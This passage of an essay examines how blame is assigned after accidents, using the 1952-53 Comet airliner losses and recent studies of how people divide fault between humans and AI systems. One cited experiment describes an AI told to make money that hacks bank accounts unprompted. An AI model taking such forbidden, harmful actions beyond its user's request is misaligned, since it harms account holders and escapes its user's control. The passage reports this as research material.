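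Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that they acted on wrong information and that the designers had decided what information they would get. Foote was in a similar position at Rome, because his cockpit gave him no good measure of the nose angle. But he controlled the column directly, so he is a less clear example than an operator of a largely automatic plant.

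The idea of a moral crumple zone is more useful for explaining who gets blamed than for judging whether they deserve it. Before applying the term to someone, we first have to show how much that person could see and control. In the Key Largo crash, George McGee had his foot on the accelerator while he looked for his phone, so Tesla could fairly object to calling him a moral crumple zone.

### How people share out blame when AI fails

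In experiments from 2025 and 2026, whether people blamed the human when an AI was involved depended a good deal on what the human had done.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who told an AI to make money. The AI did so by hacking bank accounts, which the user had not suggested. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In another experiment the user ordered the hacking, and the scores were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. People therefore do not always blame the nearest human. They tend to blame the AI if they know that it chose the harmful method, as AIs did in several of the 2026 agent incidents.

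When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants judged the user, but not the AI, to be less of a cause. So an accident report that leaves out the designer may make the operator seem more responsible, even if every fact in it is correct.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants in all, in which a team of two made an error in processing bank loans and nobody knew which member was at fault. Participants held a human team member more responsible when the partner was an AI than when the partner was another person, by between 7 and 14 points out of 100. They did so even when asked to imagine that they were the human. Participants saw the AI as less free to act on its own, so the person seemed to be the one in charge.

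The effect is consistent across the four studies, but all of them used a bank loan scenario and none was preregistered. If it holds more widely, it is a problem for users of new technology, because people tend to blame the human when the cause is unclear, which is when the design most needs investigating.

A court cannot make an AI pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four imaginary cases and divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI itself. Of those who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

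One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI removed, this participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The company's share fell, although it had put the AI into use. Of the answers that had blamed the AI, 73 per cent shifted too much blame to the victim or the user if the company should have taken over all of the AI's share, and 27 per cent did if it is enough to scale up the other three shares in proportion.

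The 73 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because, in two of the four cases, the company in the story did not contribute to the harm, so it may have been reasonable to move the blame elsewhere. The participants also answered online and alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. The study is therefore better evidence that people can shift blame to the victim than of how often juries would do so.

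People who know a technology well may be especially quick to blame the user. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants looked at examples of AI systems behaving badly, and in every scenario some criticised the human for misunderstanding the system or continuing to use it. The more experienced users often said the person had written a poor prompt. They may well have been right, but people who have learned to work around a product's weaknesses can easily forget that others have not.

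### Cases where the local explanation held

These cases cannot show how often a local explanation is wrong, which is a serious objection to drawing lessons from them. Most are well known because somebody found a design fault, or at least had good reason to suspect one. Thousands of accidents really did happen because a pilot made an unusual mistake or the weather was exceptional, but few people write about them. Local explanations would therefore look unreliable in a collection of famous failures even if they were right 99 times in 100.

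The famous cases leave out both the local explanations that were right and the wrong ones that nobody corrected. If investigators blamed a pilot for an accident that a design fault had caused, and nothing similar happened again, the fault may never have come to light. These two omissions skew the evidence in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which has the larger effect.

One way to reduce the bias is to look at every Comet that airlines lost in the same period. Besides the aircraft lost at Rome, Karachi and Calcutta, airlines lost two more in the summer of 1953, in accidents that killed no one.

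On 25 June 1953, a Comet 1A flying from Paris to Abidjan landed at Dakar with 29 people aboard. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the probable cause of the accident was a hole in the runway, which one of the main wheels struck during an otherwise normal landing. The undercarriage leg broke off, and the aircraft slid on its belly and stopped about 40 metres past the end of the runway. It was only a few weeks old and was damaged beyond repair.

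This explanation seems to have held up. Like a storm, a hole in a runway is a rival cause to a design fault, and it could break the leg of many aircraft. The main accounts of the Comet do not describe a series of undercarriage failures. The entry does not give the size of the hole, so a stronger leg might have survived. But if most airliners would have lost a wheel there, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the accident gives no reason to suspect the Comet. The useful repair was to the runway, which would protect every type of aircraft that landed on it.

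On 25 July 1953, BOAC's Comet G-ALYR was taxiing at night at Calcutta with 42 people aboard. According to Aviation Safety Network, its taxi lights were too dim, so the crew had to use the landing lights. These overheated if left on, so the captain had to alternate between the left and right ones using a switch behind his seat. When he took his hand off the steering to reach it during a left turn, the steering centred itself and the right-hand wheels ran off the paved surface. Someone then applied power on the two right engines, which forced the undercarriage struts up into the wing and wrecked the aircraft.

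A short report that the captain let go of the steering would be true, but it would leave out three features of the aircraft that, by the same account, contributed to the mistake: the dim lights, the position of the switch and the steering that centred when released. Fitts and Jones would have recognised the problem. It was a design fault in the sense that other Comets with the same lights and switch would have shared it, though it was much less dangerous than the faults in the wing or the cabin. The details are uncertain because the entry relies on an Indian newspaper of the following day and gives no official finding.

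Of the five Comets lost between October 1952 and July 1953, two had the same take-off fault, one hit a hole, and one left the taxiway partly because of its cockpit. The finding that a storm caused the fifth loss still stands, with some doubt about the tail and the controls. Five accidents are too few to give a rate, but they show that a local explanation was sometimes adequate even for an aircraft with two serious design faults.

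Some recent cases also support the people who blamed local circumstances. NHTSA found no defect behind the claims of unintended acceleration in Teslas, and several of the 2026 agent incidents shared a single test set-up by Irregular. To estimate how often the first explanation fails, someone would need to record it for every accident of a certain kind and check a few years later whether it still held. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates the causal analysis of one incident from the search for patterns across many, and notes that the search needs a common classification and reporting system. Work on such a system for AI incidents is still at an early stage.

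### The cost of suspecting every design

Treating every accident as a possible design fault would reduce the risk of being misled by a local explanation, but it could also keep aircraft out of service and divert engineers from real faults to ones that do not exist. A design change may also make the product worse, as the drooped leading edge slightly slowed every Comet flight.

Even a sound aircraft can easily arouse suspicion of a design fault, because accidents come in many kinds. Suppose there are 20 kinds, and a sound aircraft averages 0.05 accidents of each kind per year. It then has a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident in a year, so a regulator that assumed a fault after every accident would wrongly suspect it in most years. The chance of two or more accidents of the same kind in a year is only about 2.4 per cent. A repeated pattern is therefore much better evidence of a fault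 than a single accident, provided that people do not define the pattern so loosely that any two accidents fit it.

This also affects the probabilities worked out for Rome, which were based on a 10 per cent initial chance of one particular fault. If that 10 per cent is divided equally among 20 kinds of fault, each starts at 0.5 per cent. One nose-high accident then raises the probability of the particular fault to about 4 per cent, and two raise it to 44 per cent. De Havilland had reason to start with a higher figure, because its own tests had found that the wing partly stalled at 9 degrees. Without such evidence, a single accident should leave the probability well below 46 per cent.

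A study of AI at work shows how easy it is to find design faults when there are many places to look. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) compared the AI systems in reported incidents with what workers said they wanted for the same tasks, using 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative and practical. They used a language model to judge from news reports whether the system had the wrong trait and whether the incident would still have happened with the right one. By this measure, mismatches had caused 83 per cent of the incidents.

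The researchers checked an earlier step of the classification against human judgements, but a design with up to 12 chances to be wrong will often seem wrong somewhere. If the model mistakenly found a harmful mismatch on each pair 14 per cent of the time, and the mistakes were independent, it would find at least one in 84 per cent of incidents. The high percentage alone is therefore poor evidence that design caused the incidents, though some of the mismatches may be real.

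The broader view that accidents come from whole systems has a similar difficulty. Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents can happen when every component works as intended, and that safety depends on organisations and incentives as well as technology. The Rome accident supports the first point. But a designer or manager could have done something differently before nearly every accident. If that is enough to blame the design, the claim that the design was at fault can hardly ever be wrong, and it no longer helps anyone decide which product to change.

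*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers a more workable approach, which is to look for "system factors" as well as the circumstances of the particular case. System factors are choices in training, development and design that make an agent prone to incidents. They are treated as hypotheses that need evidence. An agent's developer can often get that evidence by running the agent again, which is far less disruptive than withdrawing a product from its users.

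The probability needed to justify a response depends on what the response costs. Suppose that leaving a real fault alone would cost 100 units in deaths and damage. A series of tests costs 1 unit and would find and prevent the problem four times in five. The tests are worth doing if:

probability of a fault × 0.8 × 100 > 1

The tests are worth doing if the probability of a design fault is above 1.25 per cent. Grounding the fleet costs 60 units and prevents all the harm, so it is worth doing only above 60 per cent. On the earlier figures, one nose-high accident raises the probability to 46 per cent, which would justify the tests but not the grounding, and two raise it to 95 per cent, which would justify both. With the lower starting probability of 0.5 per cent, one accident would still justify the tests, but even two would not justify the grounding.

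The units are invented, and no regulator could measure them this precisely. But searching for a fault usually takes far fewer resources than acting as if the fault were proven, so the search can begin much earlier and on much weaker evidence. De Havilland could have run its inexpensive trial of the new leading edge in the winter after the Rome accident.
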